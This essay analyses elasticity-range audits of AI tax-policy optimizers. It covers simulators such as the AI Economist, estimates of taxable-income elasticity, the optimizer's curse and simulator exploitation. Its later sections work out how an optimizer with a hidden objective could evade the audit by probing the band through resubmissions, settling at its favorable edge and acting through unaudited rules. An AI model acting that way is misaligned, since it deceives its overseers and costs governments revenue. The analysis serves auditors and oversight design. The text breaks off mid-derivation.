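# What an AI policy optimizer can hide from an elasticity-range audit

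## Tax simulators, elasticities and the audit

A policy simulator is a computer model of an economy in which researchers can change a tax or benefit rule and see how simulated people respond. A policy optimizer searches for the policy settings that score best in the simulator. The score might be tax revenue, the well-being of poorer households, or some mix of equality and output. Since 2020, several research groups have built optimizers with machine learning and applied them to income tax, where economists already have formulas for good rates and many estimates of how taxpayers react.

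Outsiders can use those estimates to check the optimizer. If simulated workers barely react to taxes while real workers react a lot, the optimizer will recommend high rates that score well in the simulation but do worse in the real economy. In an elasticity-range audit, an auditor looks for this problem by comparing the optimizer's rates with those the published estimates would justify. Because the estimates disagree, a range of rates passes. An optimizer pursuing a different goal from its stated one could choose whichever rates in that range best served that goal.

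### A simulated economy that learns

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small game world called Gather-Trade-Build for *The AI Economist*. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which stays fixed throughout the game. Moving, gathering, trading and building all take effort. Each agent is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward rises with money after tax, though each further coin adds less, and falls with effort. The agents learn how to react to taxes rather than being programmed to react in a set way. They also learn to divide the labor, with the skilled agents building and the others gathering materials to sell to them.

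Another neural network, the planner, sets the taxes. The game lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner picks a marginal rate (the rate on the next coin of income) for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points. That allows 21 to the seventh power, or about 1.8 billion, schedules. The game then divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner receives data on market prices, inventories and last year's incomes, but not on the agents' skills. In one set of experiments, its reward is the agents' average utility, weighted toward those with low incomes. In another, it is equality multiplied by total output.

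Training the agents and the planner at once is unstable because every new tax schedule changes what the agents should do, and every change in their behavior changes the planner's score. Zheng and colleagues first let the agents practice without taxes for 50 million steps. They then phased taxes in over the next billion steps, at first keeping the planner's choices close to random so that the agents encountered many schedules before the planner began to optimize.

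For comparison, the researchers used economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and one number for how strongly people respond to taxes. In a much simpler economy, where 100 workers choose their hours once, the planner learned nearly the same schedule as the formula gave. In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner beat the Saez schedule by 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times output with four agents, and by 2% and 8.6% with ten. The researchers had searched for the response number that made the Saez schedule score highest, so they were comparing the planner with a strong baseline.

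The winning schedule in the four-agent game looks odd because it taxes income between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and has its lowest rates just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot give an intuitive explanation of the schedules their planner finds, because the environments are too complex. Anyone who has to approve such a schedule therefore has a reason to test the rates independently instead of relying on an explanation of how the planner set them.

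High-earning agents also learned to game the tax by bunching their work into some years and resting in others, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. Under a hypothetical schedule that taxes income at 40% up to 160 coins and 10% above that, an agent who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in total. An agent who earns 200 coins in one year and nothing in the other pays 68. Bunching only works where rates fall as income rises, and the researchers did not see it under a schedule modeled on the progressive US federal tax. The learned planner lost revenue to bunching but still collected more than the alternatives.

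### People in the game, and the responses it leaves out

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in the first version of *The AI Economist*, also tested a learned schedule on human players. They recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Groups of four played five-minute episodes under four systems in random order: no tax, US federal rates, the Saez schedule, and a learned schedule with high rates in the middle that the researchers called "Camelback". Each player earned 5 dollars plus a bonus of up to 10 dollars that grew with their utility in the game.

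The researchers did not retrain the schedule for people, but they changed the game. They switched off trading, because no interface they tried was usable enough, and made building the only action that required effort. They also divided the bracket cutoffs by three, since people produced less than the trained agents had. In the first batch of episodes, Camelback did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times output and significantly better than no tax. In the second batch, it beat all three alternatives on welfare weighted toward the poorer players. The researchers left out 14 of the 125 episodes, those with total output below 1,000 coins, because of connection trouble and idle players. That is a fair reason, but a tax can also depress output, so the filter is not quite neutral between tax systems.

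The experiment is decent evidence that the schedule does not depend on some quirk of the trained networks. It is much weaker evidence about the real economy, because the human players were bound by the same rules as the networks. They could not hide coins, hire an accountant, move to another map or respond in any other way the game omits.

Gather-Trade-Build omits many behavioral margins, the economist's term for the ways people can respond to a policy, such as working less, relabeling income or moving away. Zheng and colleagues state that their agents cannot hide income from the planner, so there is tax gaming but no evasion. The economy is closed: all the revenue goes back to the same agents, and none of them can leave. Every coin gained in a year counts as that year's income, so agents cannot relabel wages as a more lightly taxed kind of income. The pay for a house depends on skill alone,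 so nobody bargains over it. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2011) models high earners as responding through three channels: labor supply, tax avoidance, and bargaining over pay. Gather-Trade-Build has the first and, because agents can shift income between years, part of the second. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge such limits and warn against applying their conclusions to the real world.

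### Language models as taxpayers and planners

Two papers from 2025 replace the trained networks with large language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers, each played by a language model with a short biography, and draws their skills from a distribution fitted to US Census income data. One biography describes a 32-year-old startup founder who feels that higher taxes punish success. The planner is also a language model. Its prompt lists past tax schedules and the welfare they produced, and it outputs a change of up to 20 percentage points for each bracket. In one variant, the model playing a worker also judges whether that worker is satisfied with the taxes. Dissatisfaction lowers the worker's utility, and a mismatch in a single bracket halves it. In that variant, the welfare the planner maximizes therefore depends partly on a language model's guess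 about how founders and teachers feel about taxes.

Karten and colleagues' results show only that their planner comes close to Saez-style tax schedules in welfare. With seven brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, while a Saez-style schedule tuned by grid search raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. Their abstract claims improved welfare relative to Saez solutions, which may refer to the fact that both of these Saez schedules started from the planner's own solution and improved on it.

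Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, simulate 50 language-model households over 120 months, with changing prices, wages, savings and unemployment. They report that in the long run their planner beats the Saez schedule, US federal rates and an untaxed economy on equality times productivity. Their untaxed economy also has the lowest productivity of the four, whereas in Gather-Trade-Build the untaxed economy always has the highest. The simulators differ in many ways, and each result could be correct for its own simulator, but a planner in TaxAgent has far less reason to hold rates down. Before anyone acts on either planner's advice, it would be good to know which simulator resembles the real economy, and that requires a measure of behavior that applies to both simulated and real taxpayers.

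### From an elasticity to a top tax rate

Economists measure how strongly people respond to an incentive with an elasticity, the percentage change in a behavior per one percent change in the incentive. For income tax, the incentive is the net-of-tax rate, the share of any extra income that the earner keeps (one minus the marginal tax rate). The elasticity of taxable income (ETI) is the percentage change in reported taxable income per one percent change in the net-of-tax rate. If the marginal rate rises from 40% to 46%, the net-of-tax rate falls from 60% to 54%, a 10% drop. With an ETI of 0.25, reported taxable income then falls by about 2.5%.

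The elasticity of taxable income (ETI) measures changes in reported income, so it does not distinguish between a surgeon who works fewer hours and one who finds a better tax lawyer, since both report less. This distinction often makes no difference to tax revenue, so a single number can summarize many kinds of behavioral response.

The other ingredient is the shape of the income distribution at the top. Take everyone with income above some threshold $z^*$ and let $z_m$ be their average income. The Pareto parameter is

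$$a = \frac{z_m}{z_m - z^*}.$$

The Pareto parameter describes how thin the top tail of incomes is, with larger values meaning a thinner tail. It is about 1.5 for top US incomes, so people above a high threshold earn about three times the threshold on average. If the threshold is 400,000 dollars, their average income is about 1.2 million dollars.

Now suppose that a government wants as much revenue as possible from a single rate $t$ on income above the threshold. Let $e$ be the ETI of the people up there, and consider a tiny increase $dt$ in the rate. Two things happen, counted per top earner:

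1. If nobody changed behavior, revenue would rise by $(z_m - z^*)\,dt$, because the rate applies only to the part of income above the threshold.
2. People do respond. The net-of-tax rate falls by the proportion $dt/(1-t)$, so reported income falls by $e\,z_m\,dt/(1-t)$. The government was collecting the share $t$ of that income and loses $t\,e\,z_m\,dt/(1-t)$.

As long as the gain exceeds the loss, raising the rate brings in money. At the best rate the two are equal:

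$$z_m - z^* = \frac{t}{1-t}\,e\,z_m .$$

Dividing both sides by $z_m - z^*$ turns the right-hand side into $a\,e\,t/(1-t)$, and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{1}{1 + a e}.$$

With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the revenue-maximizing top rate is 1/1.375, or about 73%. Diamond and Saez (2011) made this figure well known in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*. The derivation assumes that the top rate changes only incomes above the threshold, and that the government places no value on an extra dollar for top earners. In an appendix, Karten and colleagues relax the second assumption and derive the more general formula $(1-G)/(1-G+ae)$, where $G$ is the weight society puts on income at the top. Setting $G$ to zero gives the revenue-maximizing rate.

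As a critique from the Cato Institute points out, the 73% is the combined marginal rate, including state and payroll taxes. People sometimes misread it as the top federal income tax rate. A hostile blog post, The Money Illusion's *Saez and Diamond explain taxes in the Journal of Economic Propaganda*, reproduces another calculation from Diamond and Saez, for a tax with a broader base and no deductions. In that calculation, the elasticity is 0.17, the combined rate is 80%, and the corresponding federal rate is 76%. As the example shows, closing loopholes lowers the ETI, so an estimate from one tax system need not hold for another.

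### How the audit works

With the formula in hand, an auditor can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the published range, the interval of elasticity estimates that count as plausible, from $e_{low}$ to $e_{high}$, and take $a$ from income data.
2. Convert the range into a band of tax rates. The high elasticity gives the bottom of the band, $1/(1 + a\,e_{high})$, and the low elasticity gives the top, $1/(1 + a\,e_{low})$.
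3. Express the optimizer's top rate as a combined rate, so that it is comparable.
4. Pass the policy if its rate lies inside the band, and otherwise send it back or ask for an explanation.

An invented range of 0.2 to 0.3 is narrower than the published ones. With $a = 1.5$, it still gives a band from 69% to 77%, which is eight percentage points wide.

The same test also runs backward. Instead of turning elasticities into rates, the auditor turns the chosen rate into an elasticity. The implied elasticity of a rate $t$ is the elasticity at which that rate would be the best one under the audit's formula, and rearranging the formula gives

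$$e = \frac{1-t}{a\,t}.$$

| Combined top rate | Implied elasticity (a = 1.5) | Result for a range of 0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | fails |
| 60% | 0.44 | fails |
| 70% | 0.29 | passes |
| 75% | 0.22 | passes |
| 80% | 0.17 | fails |

I find the backward version more informative for a reviewer, because it converts a rate into a claim about people.

An optimizer that sets a combined top rate of 50% to maximize revenue behaves as if top earners had an elasticity of 0.67, and a tax economist can judge whether that is believable. A government that cares somewhat about top earners would choose lower rates than the revenue-maximizing one. For such a government, the auditor has to fix the weight $G$ on top earners beforehand and multiply the implied elasticity by $1-G$. If $G$ stays open, almost any low rate can be matched to a believable elasticity by choosing $G$ to fit.

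A variant of the audit examines the simulator instead of the chosen rates. The auditor varies the tax inside the simulation, records how much income the simulated workers report, and checks whether the resulting elasticity falls in the published range. Zheng and colleagues measured this elasticity, though not for an audit. They ran their economy under a series of flat taxes and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of total income against the logarithm of the net-of-tax rate. The slope, about 0.87, is the elasticity. In *TaxAgent*'s economy, where output is lowest without any tax, the same method would probably give a strange elasticity that an auditor would be right to question.

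The two versions of the audit can disagree even when everyone is honest. When Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities in the Saez formula, an elasticity of about 3 produced the schedule with the most welfare, though the measured value was 0.87. They attribute much of the gap to interactions between agents. When a high rate makes the best builder buy less wood and stone, the poorer agents who sell these materials also lose income, and the formula leaves out that loss. An auditor who insisted on the measured value would have rejected the better schedule, so a failed audit is a reason to ask questions but does not prove an error. A pass can also mislead, because an elasticity averaged over the whole economy can be realistic while the response of one income group is far from realistic. Zheng and colleagues could not check this closely in their own game because their estimates for separate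 income levels were too noisy to use.

### Exploitation without intent

Simulator exploitation means raising the simulated score through an error in the simulator, so the gain would not appear in the real economy. Any search for the highest score will do this, even if no one intends it.

Suppose the simulated top earners have an elasticity of 0.2 and the real ones 0.3. An optimizer that only maximizes revenue will choose 77%, the rate that raises the most in the simulator. At that rate, the gain and the loss from a further small increase are equal in the simulator. The loss is proportional to the elasticity, so in the real economy the government loses $1.50 through top earners' responses for every dollar the increase would raise if nobody responded. The rate is therefore too high, and the government will collect less than the simulator predicted, even though the optimizer did what its designers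 asked. The optimizer also passes the audit from the example above, because 0.2 is inside the range.

Random error has a similar effect, even when the simulator is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decisions in general. Each option's estimated value, taken alone, is as likely to be too high as too low. But the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high, so on average the chosen option turns out worse than estimated. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest case, in which three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

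The effect grows with the number of options. For $n$ equally good policies with independent normal errors, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by the expected maximum of the $n$ errors, which is about 1.5 standard errors for 10 policies and 3.2 for 1,000. For the 1.8 billion schedules open to the AI Economist's planner, it would be a little over six, but this is more an upper limit than an estimate because similar schedules share most of their errors and the planner does not score each one separately. The effect is also smaller when some policies really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures after finding a mistake in their model, and confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

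Running the simulation more often reduces random error. But an error in the model itself, such as an elasticity of 0.2 where the real one is 0.3, is the same in every run, so more runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training with different random starting points, the planner settled on similar schedules each time. This agreement shows that the training is reliable, but all the runs would share any mistake in the game. The schedules differed much more between versions of the game, for instance when a different set of agents started near the resources, with a median distance of 0.57 between versions against 0.15 within one. Optimized rates can evidently depend on details that a model of a real country might easily get wrong.

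### Adding a hidden aim

The optimizer described so far pursues only the objective its designers gave it. A hidden objective is an aim the optimizer pursues that differs from the one it was given, such as protecting the after-tax income of some group or pushing money toward one region or industry. It could come from someone who tampered with the training, or from training that went wrong without anyone noticing. Zheng and colleagues raise the first possibility in their discussion of ethics, warning that someone could manipulate a future, larger version of their system to increase inequality and hide this behind the results of an AI. For now the adversarial optimizer is a hypothesis. There is no documented case of a tax planner with a hidden objective, and none of the systems described above shows any sign of one.

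The harm such an optimizer could do without failing the audit has a natural measure. Write $H(p)$ for how well a policy $p$ serves the hidden objective, $A$ for the set of policies that pass, and $p_0$ for the honest policy, the one that an optimizer with only the official goal would have proposed. The undetected gain is

$$\max_{p \in A} H(p) - H(p_0),$$

the most that a policy passing the audit can add to the hidden objective, compared with the honest policy. If the hidden aim is to enrich top earners, for example, and only the top rate is open to choice, the undetected gain is what they keep at the lowest passing rate minus what they keep at the honest one.

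A wider published range cannot reduce the undetected gain, because every policy that passed before still passes. The width of the band limits the gain only when the hidden objective works through the audited rate. If it works through something the auditor doesn't check, such as a lower bracket or the definition of taxable income, the gain can be large even when the top rate is in the middle of the band.

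The definition also requires an honest policy for comparison, which is hard to identify in some designs. Wang and colleagues' prompt gives the planner "total freedom" and tells it to build the society it considers best. With such instructions, an outsider could hardly tell a hidden objective from the planner's honest opinion.

An adversary needs to know two things to make full use of its position. The first is the band, which is the easier one to learn because the formula is in textbooks and the estimates are in journals, and a language model may well have been trained on both. Even an optimizer that knew neither could find the band if it were allowed to resubmit rejected policies. Starting from one rate that passes, it would need about seven pass-or-fail results to locate each edge to within a percentage point.

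The second kind of knowledge is where the simulator differs from the real world. Deliberate concealment requires it, because an optimizer choosing a policy that looks good in the simulator but serves another purpose in reality has to predict both outcomes. Ordinary exploitation does not, because the search favors high scores whether or not the gains are real. The AI Economist's planner could not make both predictions. It is trained from scratch on prices, inventories, tax rates and incomes inside the game and has no information about any outside economy, so a deception of this kind would have to come from the people who train it. A language-model planner can infer from a description of the simulator that nobody is able to emigrate, and its training data may include economists' findings on how many rich people do. An adversary without this second kind of knowledge can still move to whichever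 edge of the band serves its aim.

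## How wide the published ranges are

An auditor looking up the elasticity of taxable income will soon find a widely cited survey, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2010). It concludes that the best available estimates run from 0.12 to 0.40. With a Pareto parameter of 1.5, an elasticity of 0.12 justifies a top rate of about 85%, and 0.40 justifies 62.5%. An audit that adopted this range would pass any combined top rate between those two rates, a band 22 percentage points wide.

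The range is less certain than it looks. In the same sentence, Saez and colleagues write that there are "no truly convincing estimates of the long-run elasticity". The range also covers taxpayers in general, whereas the top-rate formula needs the elasticity of people at the top, and Saez and colleagues see much evidence that high earners respond more strongly. One of the best-known studies in their survey, by Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez in 2002, estimates an elasticity of 0.57 for people with incomes above $100,000, which would justify a top rate of only 54%, well below the band. The study's estimates for lower income groups are 0.11 and 0.18, but the samples are too noisy to establish that the groups differ.

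The two ends of the range match Gruber and Saez's main results for all taxpayers, which are 0.40 for taxable income and 0.12 for broad income, meaning income before deductions. If the survey's range came from there, it would mix two different quantities. Neisser (2021), in *Essays in Public Finance*, lists a standard error of 0.144 for the 0.40 estimate, so a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.68, which is wider than the whole published range. The corresponding tax rates run from 85% down to 49%.

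### Why the estimates disagree

To estimate an elasticity, a researcher has to compare the income people reported with the income they would have reported under another tax rate, which nobody observes. The US tax increase of 1993, which raised the top federal rate from 31% to 39.6%, shows the difficulty. Bill Clinton had promised the increase before he won the election in late 1992, so high earners had time to move income into 1992. Saez and colleagues get an elasticity of 0.45 when they compare the income share of the top 1% in 1992 and 1993, but a negative one when they compare 1991 with 1994, which would imply that higher taxes made people report more income.

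Over longer periods, it is hard to separate the effect of tax cuts from other causes of rising inequality. Top tax rates fell between 1960 and 2006 while the top 1%'s share of income grew, and a simple regression over those years gives an elasticity of 1.71. That estimate depends on attributing the whole increase in that share to tax cuts, but other causes almost certainly contributed. Adding time trends lowers the estimate, though it stays above 0.5, and nobody knows which trend is right.

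Martin Feldstein's 1995 study, the first to follow individual taxpayers through a reform, used the Tax Reform Act of 1986 and found elasticities between 1 and 3. Its top group had 57 tax returns. Later researchers, with more data and better methods, found much smaller responses. Seth Giertz, for example, estimated 0.20 for the 1990s, about half what the same method gave for the 1980s.

Some of the large response to the 1986 reform was reclassified income. The reform cut the top individual rate below the corporate rate, and many businesses then switched to a legal form whose profits appear on the owners' personal tax returns. This raised personal taxable income and lowered corporate taxable income. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, considers such shifting the biggest remaining weakness of the empirical work. He argues that researchers should measure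 how total tax revenue responds, across all taxes and over several years, because that is what matters to the government.

In an example from Saez and colleagues, half of the income that disappears from personal tax returns turns up elsewhere and is taxed at 30%. With an elasticity of 0.25, correcting for this raises the revenue-maximizing top rate from 73% to 77%. The same correction raises the band for the full elasticity range of 0.12 to 0.40 to 68–87%. An auditor who leaves it out may reject a rate of 86% that the evidence would support, or pass one of 64% that is too low.

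### What 1,720 estimates have in common

Neisser studied this disagreement by collecting 1,720 estimates from 61 studies and running a meta-regression, which relates the size of each estimate to the method and data behind it. She gave more weight to precise estimates and treated two kinds separately. Estimates before deductions measure the response of total or gross income and have a mean of 0.287. Estimates after deductions measure the response of taxable income, which also changes when people deduct more, and have a mean of 0.403. About 90% of all estimates lie between −1 and 1.

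The after-deduction estimates depend heavily on how a study separates tax effects from other changes in income. High incomes may grow faster for reasons unrelated to tax, and people who have an unusually good year tend to earn less the next. Researchers therefore control for each taxpayer's starting income. The simple control is the logarithm of that income. A more elaborate one, which Kopczuk introduced, separates lasting income from temporary ups and downs. For otherwise standard studies of three-year income changes, Neisser's regression predicts an average elasticity of 0.445 with the simple control and 0.074 with the elaborate one. The higher elasticity justifies a top tax rate of 60%, and the lower one justifies 90%.

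The method of predicting each taxpayer's change in tax rate matters as well. Most studies apply the new tax law to the taxpayer's old income, so that the predicted change doesn't include the response they are trying to measure. A newer approach uses income from further back, because income in the year just before a reform may already be unusual. Combined with the simple control and changes over two years, this approach gives an average of 0.887, which justifies a rate of only 43%. (Neisser's text has 0.827 and about 45%, but the coefficients in her regression add up to 0.887.)

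The values 0.074 and 0.887 are averages for particular combinations of methods. Some combinations are better than others, so it would be a mistake to treat the two values as equally likely for any one country. But Neisser concludes that it remains unclear which income control is right. Richer controls always lower the estimates, possibly in part by removing real responses to tax. An auditor can't settle this by reading more papers, because researchers haven't resolved it.

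Estimates before deductions vary much less, with averages from 0.053 to 0.120. The choice of method therefore matters mainly for the part of the response that involves deductions.

### Estimates that researchers prefer to report

All of these figures come from results that researchers chose to report. Researchers may drop a result because it is statistically insignificant or looks implausible, and almost any economist would find a negative elasticity implausible. Neisser finds signs of both. Too many results, especially among the after-deduction estimates, fall just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, and too few fall just below it. Estimates also cluster between 0 and 0.4, and again just under 1.

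She compares the size of the estimates with their precision to see which way selection biases the averages. Without selection, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the same value as precise ones. Among estimates for income before deductions, the imprecise ones are clearly larger, which suggests that small and negative results are missing. If so, the true elasticity is probably lower than the average estimate, which would justify a higher tax rate.

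For estimates after deductions, Neisser sees selection in both directions, with the downward selection probably stronger. If so, the true elasticity is higher than the average estimate and the audit's band is too high. The evidence for this is weaker. In her simplest test, the precision of these estimates is almost unrelated to their size, so the case rests mostly on the shape of their distribution, and she acknowledges that irregular data or weak studies could also make that shape uneven.

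The location of the cluster is still a problem for the audit. In an earlier version of the work, *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Neisser (2018) describes an aversion to reporting estimates above 0.4 and calculates that, under certain assumptions, this amounts to an aversion to optimal top rates below 52%. With the running example's Pareto parameter of 1.5, the cutoff would be 62.5%, which is also the bottom of the band that follows from Saez and colleagues' range. That lower limit may therefore partly reflect what researchers were comfortable publishing. If the true elasticity of top earners were 0.5, an honest optimizer would propose 57% and fail the audit, while one that proposed 80% would pass.

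### Choosing a source means choosing a band

The table turns four sets of published estimates into bands of revenue-maximizing rates, again with a Pareto parameter of 1.5.

| Source of the range | Elasticities | Top rates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Saez and colleagues, best estimates | 0.12 to 0.40 | 62.5% to 85% |
| Neisser, averages by method, after deductions | 0.07 to 0.89 | 43% to 90% |
| Neisser, averages by method, before deductions | 0.05 to 0.12 | 85% to 93% |
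| Feldstein's 1995 study of the 1986 reform | 1 to 3 | 18% to 40% |

Combined top rates of 50% and 90% both fail against the survey's range. The 90% rate passes against both sets of Neisser's averages, and the 50% rate passes against the after-deduction set. The elasticity of 0.87 that Zheng and colleagues measured in their simulated economy would also fail against the survey but just pass against Neisser's after-deduction averages. An auditor relying only on Feldstein in 1995 would have rejected every rate the survey now supports.

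Feldstein's estimates are out of date, and estimates before deductions are the wrong benchmark for most existing income taxes because they suit a tax without deductions. The remaining choice is between the survey's narrow range, which depends on the judgment of three experts, and the wide range of method averages, which includes methods that many economists would reject. An audit that uses the narrow range will reject honest policies more often, but using the wide range increases the room for an optimizer with a hidden objective from 22 to 47 percentage points.

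I would rather have the narrow range with a written reason for each end. But it probably matters more that an optimizer's developers choose the range before they see its proposed rate. If they choose it afterward, they can find a respectable source for almost any rate between 43% and 93%. They need not be dishonest to do this, since a source that agrees with the result naturally looks like the sensible one.

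### Small reforms and large ones

Even a perfectly measured elasticity describes only the response to the reforms researchers could study. Saez and colleagues warn that an elasticity estimated around the current tax system may not apply to a large hypothetical change. The policies in an elasticity-range audit are often large hypothetical changes.

In 2009, the combined top rate in the United States was 42.5%, counting federal and state income taxes, Medicare and sales taxes, so top earners kept 57.5 cents of an extra dollar. At 62.5%, the lowest rate that passes on the survey's range, they would keep 37.5 cents, a drop of 35%. The 1993 increase cut what they kept after federal income tax by about 12%. Every policy in the band would therefore be a much larger change than the 1993 increase, which gave such contradictory results. The tax cuts of the 1980s were also larger, but the 1986 reform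 changed the definition of taxable income too, which makes its results harder to apply to other tax changes.

Evidence from Denmark suggests the direction of the error is predictable. Raj Chetty and co-authors, whose work the survey describes, studied how Danish taxpayers cluster at the incomes where a higher rate begins. Large jumps in the tax rate implied larger elasticities than small jumps did. A plausible reason is that changing jobs or renegotiating hours takes effort, which a small tax change doesn't justify. If top earners behave the same way, estimates from small reforms understate the response to a large one, and the high end of the band is too generous.

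Most studies follow taxpayers for only one to five years, which adds to the problem. A higher tax might also influence which careers people train for or how much wealth they build up, and those effects could take decades to appear. Saez and colleagues point out that the long-run response could in theory be larger or smaller than the short-run one, since people can quickly shift income between neighboring years but cannot keep doing so forever.

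### A policy can change its own benchmark

Closing loopholes lowers the elasticity, as Diamond and Saez's calculation for a tax without deductions illustrated. Slemrod and Kopczuk (2002), in *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income*, argue that the government therefore partly chooses the elasticity. Stricter enforcement, such as more frequent tax audits, can also lower it without changing people's preferences.

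Lowering the elasticity costs money, so there is a best level for it. In Slemrod and Kopczuk's model, the government should keep strengthening a measure that lowers the elasticity until the administrative cost of going further equals the benefit. The benefits include any direct effect on people's welfare, any extra revenue at the old elasticity, and a less wasteful tax, because people respond to it less. This last benefit grows with the tax rate, so a government that wants high rates to redistribute income should put more effort into lowering the elasticity than one that is content with low rates.

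There is some evidence for this effect. Kopczuk, in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, used US tax returns from the 1980s and found that the elasticity depends on the deductions available. Saez and colleagues report that, in his results for married couples, the elasticity is about 0.12 plus 1.06 times the share of income that is deductible. By this estimate, the 1986 reform broadened the tax base enough to lower the average elasticity from 0.25 to 0.20, which raises the justified top rate from 73% to 77%.

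The evidence on enforcement is more mixed. Neisser finds lower elasticities before deductions in countries that raise more of their revenue from taxes for which employers or banks report to the authorities. Estimates after deductions show no such pattern, perhaps because only the taxpayer reports most deductions.

For the audit, this means that a policy with new rules on deductions or enforcement changes the number that the auditor should compare it with. Kopczuk's figures give a rough illustration:

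1. In an invented country, top earners can deduct 5% of their income. Their elasticity is 0.12 + 1.06 × 0.05, or about 0.17, and the revenue-maximizing top rate is 79%. An optimizer proposes that rate and passes on the survey's range.
2. A second optimizer proposes the same 79% together with new deductions that raise the deductible share to 25%. The elasticity rises to about 0.39, and the revenue-maximizing rate falls to 63%.
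3. The second policy also passes, because the audit looks only at the rate. Yet for every dollar that a small further increase would raise if nobody responded, the government would lose about $2.20 through top earners' responses.

The auditor would have to estimate the elasticity for the proposed set of deductions and test the rate against that estimate. Checking the new elasticity against the published range would not help, because 0.17 and 0.39 are both inside it. Kopczuk's formula shows which way the benchmark should move, but it is a weak basis for estimating the elasticity, since it comes from people at all income levels and from a reform that changed the tax base by only about 4.5 percentage points.

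### Rates that no reasonable range supports

Despite these problems, the benchmark is still worth keeping, because some simulator errors are far larger than the disagreements among economists. If simulated workers don't respond to taxes at all, an optimizer that maximizes revenue will set the top rate at 100%, which every range in the table rules out. If the workers respond far too strongly, it might set the rate at 30%. That rate implies an elasticity of 1.56, nearly twice the highest of Neisser's averages, and an auditor would find support for it only in the early studies of the 1986 reform.

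Neisser's after-deduction averages give the widest range that a careful auditor might accept today, and an auditor using that range would still reject top rates below 43% or above 90%. The check requires one formula and a few published numbers, but no access to the simulator's code. If a top rate of 30% would best serve an optimizer's hidden objective, the lowest rate it could propose and still pass is 43%, or 62.5% if the auditor uses the survey's range, though it might still achieve that objective through another part of the policy.

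## Settling at the favorable edge of a range

If the auditor uses the survey's range of 0.12 to 0.40, an optimizer whose hidden objective calls for a top rate of 30% will propose 62.5%, the lowest rate the audit allows. Economists say that the constraint binds, because the optimizer would propose a lower rate without the audit.

Let $H(t)$ measure how well a top rate $t$ serves the hidden objective. The optimizer can settle strictly inside the band only at a peak of $H$, because anywhere else a small change in the rate would raise $H$. If $H$ keeps rising as the rate falls from 85% to 62.5%, it has no peak inside the band, and the best available rate is the lower edge. The steepness of $H$ at that edge is then the gain in $H$ per percentage point if the auditor lowered the edge.

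Either edge can be the favorable one. An optimizer that secretly favors top earners would choose the lower edge. One that favors tax advisers might choose the upper edge, because hiding a dollar from a higher tax saves clients more, so they will pay more for advice. One that favors a neighboring country hoping to attract rich residents might also choose the upper edge. Some hidden aims favor neither edge. If the aim is to send public money to one region, a larger budget helps, so the optimizer has good reason to choose the top rate that raises the most revenue.

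A hidden preference can also be too weak to push the rate to the edge of the band. Suppose the optimizer's objective includes revenue but also values an extra dollar for top earners at $G$ dollars of revenue. Its preferred rate is $(1-G)/(1-G+ae)$, the same formula a government that openly cared about top earners would use. With a Pareto parameter of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25, a $G$ of 0.2 gives 68%, well inside the band. A $G$ of 0.375 gives exactly 62.5%, the edge. Any larger $G$ gives a rate below the band, which the audit would reject, so the optimizer stays at 62.5%. Optimizers with preferred rates of 60% and 10% therefore both propose 62.5%, and the auditor cannot infer the strength of the hidden preference from that rate.

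### What the move costs, and who gains

To price the move, assume that the true elasticity is 0.25 and that each top earner's reported income is proportional to $(1-t)^e$. A higher rate shrinks incomes above the threshold and pushes some people below it. When incomes follow a Pareto distribution, the two effects together make total income above the threshold proportional to $(1-t)^{ae}$. Revenue from the top bracket is the rate times that income:

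$$R(t) \propto t\,(1-t)^{ae}.$$

It peaks at $1/(1+ae)$, or 73%, as before.

If top earners average $1.2 million at that rate and the threshold is $400,000, the bracket raises about $581,800 per top earner. If the rate fell to 62.5% and nobody responded, the government would lose $81,800 of that. But top earners would keep 37.5 cents of an extra dollar instead of 27, and their income above the threshold would grow by about 13%. Tax on the extra income would bring back $63,400, so the net loss would be $18,400, or about 3% of the bracket's revenue.

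The change is worth about $87,200 to each top earner, nearly five dollars for every dollar of revenue the government loses. Each saves the $81,800 and gains a little from the extra income, after allowing for the effort of earning it. This assumes that the extra income comes from extra work. If some of it comes from harder bargaining over pay, one of the channels in Piketty and colleagues' model, part of the gain comes out of other people's wages.

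At the upper edge (84.7% before rounding), top earners keep only 15 cents of an extra dollar, and the government collects about 6% less than it could. At the lower edge, they keep two and a half times as much.

The same imbalance appears near the peak of any smooth objective. At the peak the slope is zero, so a small departure $\delta$ from the best rate $t^*$ costs an amount proportional to $\delta^2$. The hidden objective has no peak there, so its gain is proportional to $\delta$ itself. In the example,

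$$R(t^*+\delta) \approx R(t^*)\,(1 - 3.5\,\delta^2), \qquad H(t^*+\delta) \approx H(t^*) + H'(t^*)\,\delta .$$

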